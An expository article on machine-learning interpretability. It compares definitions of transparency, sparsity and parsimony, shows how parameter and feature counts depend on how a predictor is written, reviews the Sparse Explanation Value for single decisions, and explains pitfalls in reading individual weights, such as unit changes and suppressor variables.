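# Transparency, sparsity and parsimony in understanding how a predictor decides

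## Judges, parameters, features and what transparency means

In machine learning, a *predictor* is a single fitted function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a description of a house into a price, or a medical scan into a probability of cancer. A predictor may contain four numbers or billions. Interpretability researchers study when a person can understand how such a function gets from input to output, and how to build functions that people can understand. Practitioners often start from two counts. *Sparsity* means that few of the numbers inside the predictor are nonzero. *Parsimony* means that the predictor retains few features, which are meaningful quantities such as age or floor area. Anyone can take both counts in seconds for a formula on paper, but finding out whether someone understands the formula takes much longer, and researchers disagree about what understanding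 it would involve.

Here is a predictor small enough to take in at a glance, with invented numbers:

> price = 50 + 2 × floor area − 3 × roof age + 15 × bathrooms

A linear formula might predict a house's price, in thousands of dollars, as 50 + 2 × floor area − 3 × roof age + 15 × number of bathrooms, with area in square metres and age in years. For a house of 100 square metres with a ten-year-old roof and two bathrooms, it gives 50 + 200 − 30 + 30 = 250, or $250,000. Its *features* are floor area, roof age and the number of bathrooms. Its *parameters* are the numbers learned in training, which are the three weights (2, −3 and 15) and the intercept of 50, the starting sum before any feature contributes. The *decision process* is the multiplication and addition that produces the price from the features. Changing the parameters would give a different predictor from the same *model class*, the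 family of all linear functions. Many papers use "model" for both the single function and the family, which causes trouble because the family also includes formulas with ten thousand weights.

### Understanding from the predictor alone

Leblanc and Germain (2023), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, define a predictor's interpretability on a given task as the degree to which a given person, whom they call the *judge*, can understand its decision process by considering only the predictor. Understanding the decision process means grasping the role of each parameter and each feature and how they interact to produce the output. They call this *transparency*.

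The house formula is transparent to most adults. A judge can state that each extra square metre adds $2,000 and each extra year of roof age subtracts $3,000, whatever the house's other features. If the formula also had a term that multiplied floor area by the number of bathrooms, the judge could not price an extra square metre without knowing the number of bathrooms. This dependence is called an *interaction*, and the formula would not yet be transparent to a judge who knew every weight but missed it.

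Some features are not among a predictor's inputs. A classifier of cat pictures receives pixels, which mean nothing individually, but it may combine them into something that tracks ears or a tail. Leblanc and Germain count ears and tails as features and pixels only as inputs, so transparency for such a classifier includes knowing how it handles features like ears.

They bring in sparsity and parsimony only after all this, saying only that transparency "might be more easily obtained" when the parameters are relatively few. They speak of parsimony when that sparsity also leaves few features in use. Neither count is part of what transparency means. If we replace the feature names in the house formula with x₁, x₂ and x₃ and delete the units, the predictor still has four non-zero parameters and three features, and a judge can still work out 250 from 100, 10 and 2. But nobody could now tell what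 the −3 represents or whether it should be negative.

An explanation, as Leblanc and Germain use the word, gives a person information about the decision process that the predictor itself does not reveal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the usual form as a second model that reproduces most outputs of a black box, which is a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box completely, the black box would be unnecessary. The second model can also produce the same outputs while misrepresenting how the black box reaches them. In the American re-arrest data that Rudin discusses, race correlates with age and criminal history, so an explanation based on race could mimic a predictor that uses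 only age and criminal history.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use three estate agents to illustrate the gap between knowing what mattered to a decision and knowing how it mattered. The first gives only a price. The second adds that the roof and the backyard determined it. The third uses comparable properties to show how the roof and the backyard affected the price. Many popular explanation tools give users only the kind of information the second agent gives. Rudin and her co-authors conclude that a well-built interpretable predictor makes such tools unnecessary. Leblanc and Germain accept most of this criticism of the tools but reject the conclusion, because a judge may want some facts that the predictor doesn't contain. On either view, someone given a good explanation learns something about the predictor without reading it.

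### What matters besides the counts

Leblanc and Germain offer rules of thumb for tables of data in which every input already means something. They advise using fewer inputs and fewer non-zero parameters, simplifying the relations (additions are generally easier to follow than multiplications, and multiplications easier than logarithms), storing the parameters in fewer bits, and avoiding negative values where possible. Only the first two rules involve the kind of count discussed here. Leblanc and Germain also adopt from Rudin and colleagues other properties that affect how well a judge understands a predictor.

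Monotonicity can make a predictor easier to understand. If a judge knows that the predicted price never falls as floor area grows, she can rule out many kinds of odd behaviour without inspecting the weights. Dividing a predictor into parts can also help. Rudin and colleagues describe a loan predictor built from several small models, one for length of credit, another for history of default and so on, whose results a larger model then combines. This predictor may well have more parameters than one compact formula, but a loan officer could still find it easier to follow, since each part covers something she would have asked about anyway.

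Familiarity with a relation can have a similar effect. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, the only fitted parameter. Anyone who has taken a physics course understands it at once, even though every feature interacts with every other, so that the effect of one mass depends on the other mass and on the distance. By the rule that additions are easier, the law should be harder to grasp than the house formula.

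Researchers disagree about whether such familiarity is part of interpretability. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability by a model's structure, meaning whether one can follow or approximate how it reaches its output. This does not depend on domain knowledge. Connecting that structure to what physicists already know is a separate and later step, which they call explainability (a different use of the word from Leblanc and Germain's). They point out that Newton's law is equally interpretable whether G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ or 1. They make an exception for special values such as zero, which can make a model more transparent or simpler than a generic value would. Sparsity relies on this exception, because changing a weight to 0 removes a term from the formula a judge has to understand,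 while changing it from 3 to 2.7 does not.

The definition that ties transparency to a judge matches how people read formulas. Its drawback is that the same predictor can be transparent to a physicist and opaque to her neighbour, so no count taken from the predictor alone can determine whether it is transparent. Leblanc and Germain accept this. Their example is a predictor that estimates a city's weekly ice cream sales from a single feature, the number of drownings. One judge sees that hot weather drives both and finds the predictor sensible, while another finds it absurd.

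What counts as interpretable depends on the domain as much as on the judge. Rudin and colleagues write that sparsity is usually part of what people mean by interpretability for tabular data, but generally not for natural images. They ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels, and presumably no one would. For images, Leblanc and Germain advise first finding concepts that people can recognise, then applying the rules of thumb to those concepts.

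### Lipton's three levels of transparency

An older scheme from Lipton (2016), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, helps classify the counts. It distinguishes transparency at the level of the whole model, its components and the algorithm that trained it.

A model as a whole has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Fewer non-zero weights make this easier because there are fewer multiplications, and fewer features make it easier because there are fewer facts to look up. Lipton connects simulatability with the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. He also notes that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. A full decision tree ten levels deep, in which each test sends the case left or right, contains 1,023 tests, but any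 single prediction uses only ten of them. A person could check one loan decision from such a tree quickly and still have no idea what the tree does in general. Simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A count of all the parameters is a measure of the first.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a node in a tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Having few pieces helps much less here, because it reduces the number that need a meaning without giving a meaning to any of them, as the formula in x₁, x₂ and x₃ showed. Lipton therefore excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, however few features they have. He also warns that even a plainly labelled weight can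 mislead, since its value depends on which other features the model includes.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton writes that deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Leblanc and Germain also want the judge to know how the predictor was produced, including the training algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which the judge considers only the predictor, because a finished formula does not show how it was trained.

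Rudin and colleagues give an example in which nobody could have learned from a decision tree that a smaller and better one existed. The standard method of growing decision trees picks its tests from the top down and never revises a bad one. On a classic benchmark problem called Monk 2, it produced a tree with 16 leaves (a leaf is an end point where the tree gives its output) that was right on 69.4% of new cases. An algorithm called GOSDT, which searches for the best balance between accuracy and number of leaves, found a tree with nine leaves that was right on 73.2%.

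Limiting the number of features or non-zero parameters can even make this third level harder to reach. Leblanc and Germain point out that such limits often turn training into a difficult discrete optimisation problem. GOSDT's tree is provably optimal for the balance its user chose, but the search takes time. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested nine regression and seven classification methods on 216 datasets and found that methods which explicitly optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

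Lipton's best-known claim, which he bases on the limits of human attention, is that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. He grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people could disagree about it only within a few orders of magnitude. Nobody can follow a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep enough tree, and any of these could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that linear models often match the accuracy of deep networks only with heavily hand-engineered features, which make the models less decomposable.

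The argument seems right, and it counts against the persistent habit of assigning a level of transparency to a whole class of methods. Billa and colleagues assign each of their methods a primary level: simulatability for trees and symbolic regression, decomposability for linear models, and algorithmic transparency for a method that predicts from the most similar past cases. These labels reasonably describe what each method is good for at a modest size, but they don't help a judge assess a particular tree with a thousand tests. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability can't be compared objectively across model classes, and instead use what they call structural proxies, sparsity for linear models and size for trees.

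### Rudin's case for sparsity

If the name of the model class settles so little, the counts may look more attractive, and Rudin has made the best-known case for them. She starts from the position that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. An interpretable model is one that obeys constraints suited to its domain, and with her co-authors she later put this as an optimisation problem: choose the predictor that minimises

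> average error on the data + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy one would trade for a lower penalty. For a decision tree the penalty can be the number of leaves. For another problem it might have nothing to do with size.

Within that framework, Rudin holds that sparsity is often a useful measure for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features. One reason is that people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. Another is that a sparse model lets its reader see how the variables act jointly. Her main example is a list of three rules an algorithm learned from records in Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; otherwise it predicts no arrest. A reader can see how age and prior offences interact, since two prior offences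 lead to a prediction of arrest at 22 but not at 30. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors.

Part of the advantage she describes is fewer data-entry errors, which has little to do with understanding. She calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. Assuming independent mistakes, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries would contain one, compared with about 5% of surveys with five. That is a good reason to want few features, but it applies equally to a five-input predictor that nobody could understand.

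Rudin cautions that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others. Rudin and colleagues add that model creators generally would not equate interpretability with sparsity, and that a sparser model is not always more interpretable.

When Leblanc and Germain advise removing parameters to make a predictor easier to understand, they treat a low count as something that helps produce understanding. Billa and colleagues use a low count as a proxy, treating it as a sign that understanding is likely. Low counts and understanding could also occur together because both depend on the features. Rudin and colleagues note that very simple models do surprisingly well on tables of meaningful features, and such features also make a predictor of any size easier to read. In that case, deleting one more weight from a given predictor might not help the person trying to read it.

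## Counting parameters and counting features

Anyone who wants to simplify a predictor by deleting weights first has to know how many weights it has. That number depends on counting conventions more than the house formula suggests.

### Two counts for a formula

Suppose that training has set the parameters w₁, w₂, …, wₘ. The *L0 count* is the number of them that differ from zero:

> ‖w‖₀ = the number of positions k for which wₖ ≠ 0

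The L0 count doesn't depend on how large the nonzero weights are, so a weight of 0.001 adds as much to it as a weight of 1,000. The house formula has an L0 count of four, or three if you leave out the intercept, as many people do.

The number of retained features comes from looking at which features each term uses:

> retained features = all features that appear in some term k with wₖ ≠ 0

The house formula keeps three. As long as every feature has exactly one term to itself, the number of parameters and the number of features rise and fall together, and treating them as the same count does little harm.

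Interactions add parameters without adding features. A formula with twelve features, one weight for each, one weight for each pair of features and an intercept has 12 + 66 + 1 = 79 parameters. Setting all 66 pair weights to zero removes most of the parameters but keeps all twelve features. Removing a feature such as floor area means setting twelve weights to zero, its own and those of its eleven pairs.

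### Trees, rule lists and equations

In a decision tree, a zero doesn't mean that a part is missing. A test for temperatures below 0 °C is as much a part of the tree as a test for temperatures below 20 °C, and a leaf that outputs 0 is still a leaf. People therefore count the tree's parts instead of its non-zero numbers. The slides for *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) list the usual things to count as leaves for decision trees, parameters for neural networks and terms for linear regressions.

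A tree whose tests each have two outcomes always has one more leaf than tests. With L leaves, it contains L − 1 thresholds and L outputs, or 2L − 1 numbers. Training also chooses which feature each test uses, and this count leaves out those L − 1 choices. Depth is the largest number of tests any case can meet before reaching a leaf. A tree with 16 leaves can have a depth of 4 if it branches evenly, or 15 if every test splits off a single leaf. A judge can use the number of leaves to gauge how much there is to read in total, and the depth to gauge how long one prediction can take.

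For a rule list, people count the rules or the conditions inside them. Rudin's list for predicting arrests in Florida has three rules and a default, with five conditions (sex and age, then age and prior offences, then prior offences again) and three features. Someone who counts each end of a range such as "aged 21 to 23" as a separate condition gets eight conditions.

One can count an equation's terms, or all its constants, variables and operations. Newton's law of gravitation has one term, or nine symbols including the operations and the exponent.

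### Where the two counts come apart

A tree that predicts an insurance premium might split 15 times, always on age. It uses only one feature, so it's as parsimonious as a predictor can be, but its 15 thresholds and 16 leaf values make 31 parameters. A judge could draw it as a staircase with 16 steps. She'll understand it at a glance if the steps rise steadily, but if they jump up and down she'll want a reason for each jump.

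A medical checklist can have the opposite pattern, with many features and few parameters. Suppose it gives one point for each of 30 symptoms the patient has. Written out in full, the score has 30 features and 30 non-zero weights, but the weights are all the same, so there is only one to learn. Anyone who understands what a point means for the first symptom knows the weight of the other 29. The work is in collecting the 30 answers. If we rewrite the score as w × (number of symptoms present), the L0 count drops from 30 to 1 and nothing else changes. Engineers call weights that must share a value *tied*. Many image classifiers apply the same small set of tied weights at every position in the picture, so their L0 count depends on whether one counts a shared weight once or each time the network uses it.

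Principal components give a more extreme case. The first principal component of a dataset is a weighted sum of the features, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from case to case. Take 40 blood measurements, and call their first component c:

> c = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₄₀x₄₀
>
> risk = b × c

The risk score has one fitted coefficient, b. A doctor using it still needs all 40 measurements, unless some of the v's are exactly zero. The v's also came from data, but in an earlier step, so they aren't included in the count of one. Multiplying out the brackets gives a formula that makes the same predictions with 40 weights, b × v₁ to b × v₄₀.

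### Counts depend on how one writes the predictor

The same thing happens with only two features. Suppose a lender scores couples by their incomes, a and b, with the formula 3a + 3b. Rewritten in terms of the couple's total income s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, the formula becomes 3s + 0d, and its L0 count falls from two to one. A second lender looks only at the first partner's income and uses 6a. In the new coordinates this becomes 3s + 3d, so its count rises from one to two. Both lenders still make the same decisions. No choice of coordinates makes every predictor sparse, and an L0 count depends on how the formula is written.

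Counting features has a similar problem, because people can disagree about whether household income is one feature or two. A clerk has to collect two payslips to calculate it, but a judge may well find the total more natural than either income alone.

The most common rewriting in practice is *one-hot coding*. A category such as the purpose of a loan has no numerical value, so practitioners replace it with one column for each possible answer, containing 1 if the answer applies and 0 if it doesn't. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, coded several standard datasets this way. German Credit, which contains records of loan applicants, went from 20 features to 59 columns. Adult, which contains American census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, went from 14 to 107. Numerical features can multiply too. Stevens and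 De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, work with records of business processes, where a number may change at every step of a case. For most of their predictors, they replace each such number with five features: its minimum, maximum, mean, sum and standard deviation.

The slides by Sun, Wang and Rudin give a full linear formula for German Credit. It has 56 terms but only 20 features, because eleven of the features are categories with a separate term for each answer. One category records whether the applicant has other instalment plans, with a weight of −0.20 for none, 0.05 for a plan with a bank and 0.03 for one with a store. Every applicant falls under exactly one of these, so we can subtract 0.05 from all three weights and add 0.05 to the formula's starting sum without changing anyone's score. This makes the weights −0.25, 0 and −0.02, which lowers the category's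 L0 count from three to two. The same method works for any category whose terms cover every possible answer.

Four of the 56 weights appear on the slide as 0.0 or −0.0. The minus sign suggests a small negative number rounded to zero. Counting from the slide gives 52 non-zero weights, but counting the unrounded values might give 56. Anyone who reports an L0 count therefore has to decide how small a weight must be to count as zero.

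Which part of the predictor one counts also matters. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, a 2021 paper, fits a sparse linear formula as the last layer of a deep image network. Its inputs are "deep features", quantities that the earlier layers compute from the image. The dense and sparse versions of the last layer use the same deep features and differ only in their weights, so the low count covers only that layer, and the earlier layers are no smaller. The deep features also need interpreting, and according to the paper, standard pictures of what a deep feature responds to are often hard to read.

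*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) offers a similar warning. A PIE predictor adds a black-box component to an interpretable one. In one experiment, limiting the interpretable component to eight features hardly hurt accuracy, and the restricted version still beat every rival method except XGBoost, a popular way of combining many trees. However, the black-box component then contributed more to the predictions. The limit had moved some of the complexity into that component, which the feature count didn't cover.

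### Other meanings of the same words

The "sparsity" constraint in the PIE experiment is a limit of eight features, so by the definitions used here it concerns parsimony. Mixing the two ideas is common. In *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define sparsity as a limit on non-zero parameters. They then say that if few parameters remain, a practitioner can interpret the corresponding variables as meaningfully related to the outcome, provided that small changes in the data don't alter which ones remain. This step from parameters to variables is harmless for the linear models they have in mind, but it would fail for the principal component, where one remaining coefficient corresponds to 40 variables.

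Stevens and De Smedt use "parsimony" for the number of attributes with non-zero weights, which most authors would call sparsity, and they count after the recoding that turns one attribute into five. Their printed formula counts only weights above zero, which would drop roof age from the house formula because its weight is −3, but they write "non-zero" in the surrounding text, which is presumably what they mean. They take the weights from whatever explains the predictor. For a linear model that is the model itself, but for a black box it can be a separate explanation tool, and then the count describes the explanation. A neural network can therefore be rated more parsimonious than a logistic regression with 500 attributes, even though only the regression is open to inspection.

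Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) distinguish the two words most sharply in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, calling sparsity and parsimony "distinct and non-interchangeable". Their method explains image classifiers through concepts, which are recurring visual patterns such as brown feathers or an ocean background. It gives each image K numbers, one for how strongly each concept is present. Sparsity is the share of these numbers that are close to zero for one image. Parsimony means keeping K small, with no redundant concepts.

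Wang and his co-authors give two small examples. The first has four concepts and three images, with the lists (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each image involves only one concept, so the explanations are sparse, but the set of concepts is not parsimonious because the fourth is the average of the other three. The second has three concepts, none redundant, and the lists (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). This set is parsimonious, but each image involves two of the three concepts, which they regard as not sparse.

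The examples show that sparsity and parsimony differ, but both are counts of features, not parameters. Sparsity is measured for one image and parsimony for the whole dataset. Because the sparsity score is the share of concepts that an image doesn't use, one can, oddly, improve it by adding more unused concepts. An image that involves three concepts scores 70% if there are ten concepts in all, and 97% if there are a hundred.

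### Counting for a single decision

Someone denied a bank loan wants to know what decided her own case. She may not care how many terms the bank's formula has, and she often can't see the formula anyway. For this reason, Sun, Chen and colleagues propose counting per decision instead of per predictor, using a measure they call the *Sparse Explanation Value*, or SEV.

It applies to a classifier f that outputs 0 or 1. The *query* is the case that needs explaining, and f gives it a 1, which might stand for "high risk". The *reference* is a typical case to which f gives a 0. Its values are usually averages for numerical features and the most common answer for categories, taken either over everyone or over the opposite class. Now build mixtures of the two. For each feature, take either the query's value or the reference's value. With p features there are 2ᵖ such mixtures, and SEV comes in two versions:

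> SEV⁻ = the smallest number of features one must change from the query's value to the reference's value for f to output 0
>
> SEV⁺ = the smallest number of features one must change from the reference's value to the query's value for f to output 1

Both are L0 counts, but they count changed features and not non-zero weights.

For example, the German Credit formula with 56 terms predicted a denial for an applicant called Arun, who asked for more than $10,000. Sun, Wang and Rudin report that the credit amount alone determined this. Arun's SEV⁻ is 1 because replacing the amount with its reference value flips the prediction, even if his other 19 features stay the same. A missing credit history could likewise be enough to deny an applicant who has a job, a bank account and no criminal record.

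The two versions can differ. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe an applicant who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference applicant has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000 and holds a bachelor's degree. A scorecard with invented points reproduces their result. It gives 2 points for renting, 3 for the large loan and 2 for having only a high school education, and it rates anyone with 3 or more points as high risk.

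| Housing | Loan | Education | Points | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | 0 | Low (the reference) |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | 2 | Low |
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | High school | 2 | Low |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | 3 | High |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | High school | 4 | High |
| Rent | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | 5 | High |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | High school | 5 | High |
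| Rent | Over $10,000 | High school | 7 | High (the applicant) |

Giving the reference, a typical applicant, the large loan is enough for a high-risk prediction, so SEV⁺ is 1. For the actual applicant, no single change, including a smaller loan, brings the points below 3, but two changes can, so SEV⁻ is 2.

### How low SEV is in practice

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured SEV for four kinds of classifier on six datasets. On German Credit, the mean SEV⁺ was between 1.00 and 1.10 and the mean SEV⁻ between 1.29 and 1.74. One of these classifiers was a sum of 200 trees with up to eight leaves each, or up to 1,600 in total. Even so, a typical high-risk prediction could be explained by one or two features.

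Results on other datasets were less uniform. For a logistic regression (a linear formula whose output is converted to a probability) that predicted deaths in intensive care, reversing a prediction of death took 1.16 changes on average, but starting from a typical patient and producing a prediction of death took 4.27. On home-equity loan applications from the credit-scoring company FICO, the mean SEV⁻ for the sum of trees was 3.58.

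The comparison most relevant to sparsity uses the Adult data. A logistic regression with 87.9% of its coefficients at zero (about 13 of 107 were non-zero) had a mean SEV⁺ of 1.95. Sun, Chen and colleagues then trained another with a penalty for every case in which one change wasn't enough. None of its coefficients were zero, and its mean SEV⁺ was 1.00 (an appendix table gives 1.10). The second model gave shorter explanations despite having eight times as many non-zero coefficients, and both models were about 85% accurate.

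They say that such training reduces accuracy only negligibly. That holds for Adult, but in their appendix, the accuracy of linear classifiers that predict whether diabetes patients return to hospital fell from 62% to 56%.

A short explanation can be useless to the person who receives it if it depends on something they can't change, such as their age. A restricted version of SEV⁻ therefore keeps chosen features fixed. When Sun, Chen and colleagues ruled out age and sex in the Florida re-arrest data, 34% of the predictions of re-arrest had no explanation, because changing every permitted feature didn't flip them. Retraining cut this to about 3% and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%.

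SEV also depends on the reference, as *Improving Decision Sparsity* shows with the FICO data. Sun, Wang and Rudin moved the reference closer to the boundary between the two predictions without changing the classifier or the applicants. The mean SEV⁻ rose from 2.76 to 4.95 for one logistic regression and from 2.46 to 4.57 for another.

A distant reference keeps the count low but can produce silly explanations. Their example is a 21-year-old whose application would succeed if her credit history were 15 years long instead of three, which would mean she had been borrowing since she was six. Their main remedy is to use several references, one for each cluster of cases in the opposite class, and compare each applicant with the nearest one.

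### What a low SEV leaves unexplained

Arun's SEV of 1 explains only his denial. The next applicant may also have an SEV of 1 but for a different reason, her savings, and neither applicant learns anything about the other's case. Someone at the bank deciding whether the formula is fit for use still has to read all 56 terms.

The size of a predictor can have almost no effect on SEV. For decision trees, Sun, Wang and Rudin treat every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference. They prove that SEV is then 1 for any case whose path includes a test whose other branch leads directly to a leaf with the opposite prediction. This holds whether the tree has four leaves or four thousand. Similarly, a classifier that uses only age always has an SEV of 1, however many times it splits.

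SEV tries only two values per feature, so it misses anything the predictor does at other values. Sun, Chen and colleagues give an example, though they use it to make a different point. A classifier trained on the Florida data predicted that a 23-year-old man with one juvenile crime and two prior offences would reoffend. DiCE, a method that searches more widely for changes that flip a prediction, found that five juvenile crimes instead of one would change the prediction to "won't reoffend". Sun, Chen and colleagues call this explanation nonsensical and prefer the one from SEV⁻, which lowers the prior offences from two to one. The SEV⁻ explanation is clearly better advice for the man, but the DiCE explanation shows that the classifier would rate him as safer if he had committed more crimes as a juvenile. A judge deciding whether to trust the classifier would surely want to know that.

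Computing SEV only requires feeding mixtures of two cases into the classifier and observing the output. One can do this without seeing any parameters, even if the classifier is a neural network that nobody understands or a formula that a company keeps secret.

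## What a judge must know to read a single parameter

A judge who can see a predictor's parameters can start with just one, such as the weight of −3 on roof age in the house formula, price = 50 + 2 × floor area − 3 × roof age + 15 × bathrooms. The statement "roof age lowers the price by 3" is too vague to check, and the formula doesn't contain most of what would make it precise.

### A checklist for one weight

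1. What does the feature mean, and what is its unit? Roof age could count the years since someone built the house or since someone last replaced the roof. The weight has a unit too, here thousands of dollars per year. A weight deep inside a neural network usually fails at this step, because nobody has a name for the quantity it multiplies.

2. What is the feature's usual range? Suppose floor areas in the town run from 60 to 200 square metres, roofs from new to 30 years old, and bathrooms from one to three. Then floor area can move the price by 280, roof age by 90 and bathrooms by 30. Ranking the weights by size gives the opposite order. The range also shows where the formula is guessing. It takes $300,000 off for a 100-year-old roof, though the training data may not have included one.

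3. How did someone code the feature? A clerk may have entered 0 for every roof of unknown age. The formula then treats those roofs as new, and the −3 partly reflects whatever sort of house lacks records. If the feature is a category, the weight for one answer only means something in comparison with the weights for the other answers, as with the instalment plans in German Credit.

4. What stays fixed? The −3 compares two houses with equal floor area and equally many bathrooms. If houses with a roof one year older are also one square metre smaller on average, and have the same number of bathrooms, then the average predicted price falls by 5 per year of roof age. Holding things fixed can also make for an odd comparison. Since floor area doesn't change, the 15 is the value of a bathroom that takes its space from other rooms. An extension with a six-square-metre bathroom would add 15 + 12 = 27.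 With other features in the formula the comparison would be different, and a weight can even change sign when training leaves a feature out.

5. Which other terms contain the same feature? Suppose the formula had −5 × roof age + 0.1 × roof age². The first year would lower the price by 4.9, but the step from 30 to 31 years would raise it by 1.1. Interactions cause a similar problem. With 0.1 × floor area × bathrooms added to the house formula, the 15 would be the value of a bathroom in a house with no floor area. In a house of 100 square metres a bathroom would be worth 25.

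Knowing all this, the judge can say that among houses with the same floor area and number of bathrooms, each year since the last roof replacement lowers the predicted price by $3,000, for roofs up to about 30 years old. Removing other features from the formula would shorten her work on the last two items, because she would have fewer features to hold fixed and fewer terms to search, but it wouldn't help with the first three.

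### Large and small weights

People often skip the checklist and take a large weight to mean an important feature. A change of unit is enough to show the problem. If we measure floor area in square centimetres, the weight has to shrink by a factor of 10,000:

> 2 × 100 square metres = 200
>
> 0.0002 × 1,000,000 square centimetres = 200

The house still costs $250,000, and the prices of the other houses don't change either. If area were measured in square kilometres, the weight would be 2,000,000 and the prices would still be the same.

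Changing units never turns a non-zero weight into zero, so the exact L0 count stays the same, but a count that ignores small weights can change. Someone who treats weights below 0.001 as zero would conclude that the formula in square centimetres doesn't use floor area, yet deleting that term would lower the predicted price of this house from $250,000 to $50,000.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies) makes the weights more comparable. Each weight then gives the effect of a typical difference between houses, rather than of one square metre or one year. But the judge has to know the standard deviation to convert a weight back to dollars per square metre, and that number depends on which houses were in the data.

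### Two questions about the same weight

A judge can use the checklist to work out what the −3 does in the formula, but not how much a roof's age affects the price of a house. An owner deciding whether to replace a 20-year-old roof needs to know the second. The formula predicts a price $60,000 higher for the house with a new roof, but people who replace their roofs may also look after their plumbing, in which case some of the $60,000 is due to the plumbing.

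In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. He discusses only understanding of a model, and argues that it has to come first because nobody can ask why a predictor's behaviour fits the world without some idea of what that behaviour is. Philosophers disagree about how much of this understanding is needed. Räz reports that Sullivan considers our present understanding of machine-learning models sufficient for learning about the world with them, a view that Räz and Beisbart have challenged.

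Räz also uses the distinction to answer Lipton's warning that a weight depends on the other features in the model. Räz agrees that this is a real problem, but for understanding with the model. That seems right once training is over, because the −3 describes the same comparison between houses whatever value the weight would have had in another formula.

### A weight on an unrelated feature

Brain researchers often train a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states using data from many sensors or brain locations, then map its weights. According to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, it is a widespread misconception that sensors or locations with large weights must be strongly related to the mental state. A surgeon who relied on such a map could therefore cut in the wrong place.

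Their simplest counterexample has two sensors. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

> x₁ = s + d
>
> x₂ = d
>
> x₁ − x₂ = s

The best predictor of s has weights 1 and −1. If s and d are independent, the second sensor on its own contains no information about s, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first sensor's. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor* because it removes unwanted variation from another feature.

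A vet who weighs a cat in its carrier does the same calculation. The scale shows their combined weight, so she subtracts the carrier's. A four-kilogram cat gives 6 − 2 in a light carrier and 7 − 3 in a heavier one. Nobody would conclude from the labeled formula that heavier carriers make cats lighter, but if the scale reading is called x₁ and the carrier's weight x₂, a judge might easily conclude that a high x₂ goes with a low value of the target. To read the coefficient of −1 on x₂ correctly, the judge has to know that x₁ also includes the carrier's weight, which she can't learn by studying x₂ alone.

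A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than that of the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues construct a case with two classes whose averages differ by 3 on the first channel and are equal on the second. The noise on the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding some of the second channel cancels part of the noise on the first. The best weights are 1 for the first channel and 2 for the second. They reduce the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42 and keep the difference between the classes at 3. The correlation with the correct class is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

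One can turn the weights of a linear predictor into an answer about the world by calculating how strongly each feature varies together with the predictor's output (their covariance). In the vet's case, the covariance is positive for the scale reading and zero for the carrier, which correctly shows that the information about the cat is in the scale reading. The calculation requires data on how the features vary together, which the weights alone don't contain. It is also of little help in understanding how the formula works. Someone who deleted the carrier from the formula because its covariance was zero would get every cat's weight wrong.

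Sparsity doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained one classifier with no penalty on its weights, one with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and one with a penalty that only keeps weights small. All three had large weights in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true location of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 for the sparse classifier and 0.76 for the one with small weights. After the conversion by covariance, the correlation was at least 0.96 for all three.

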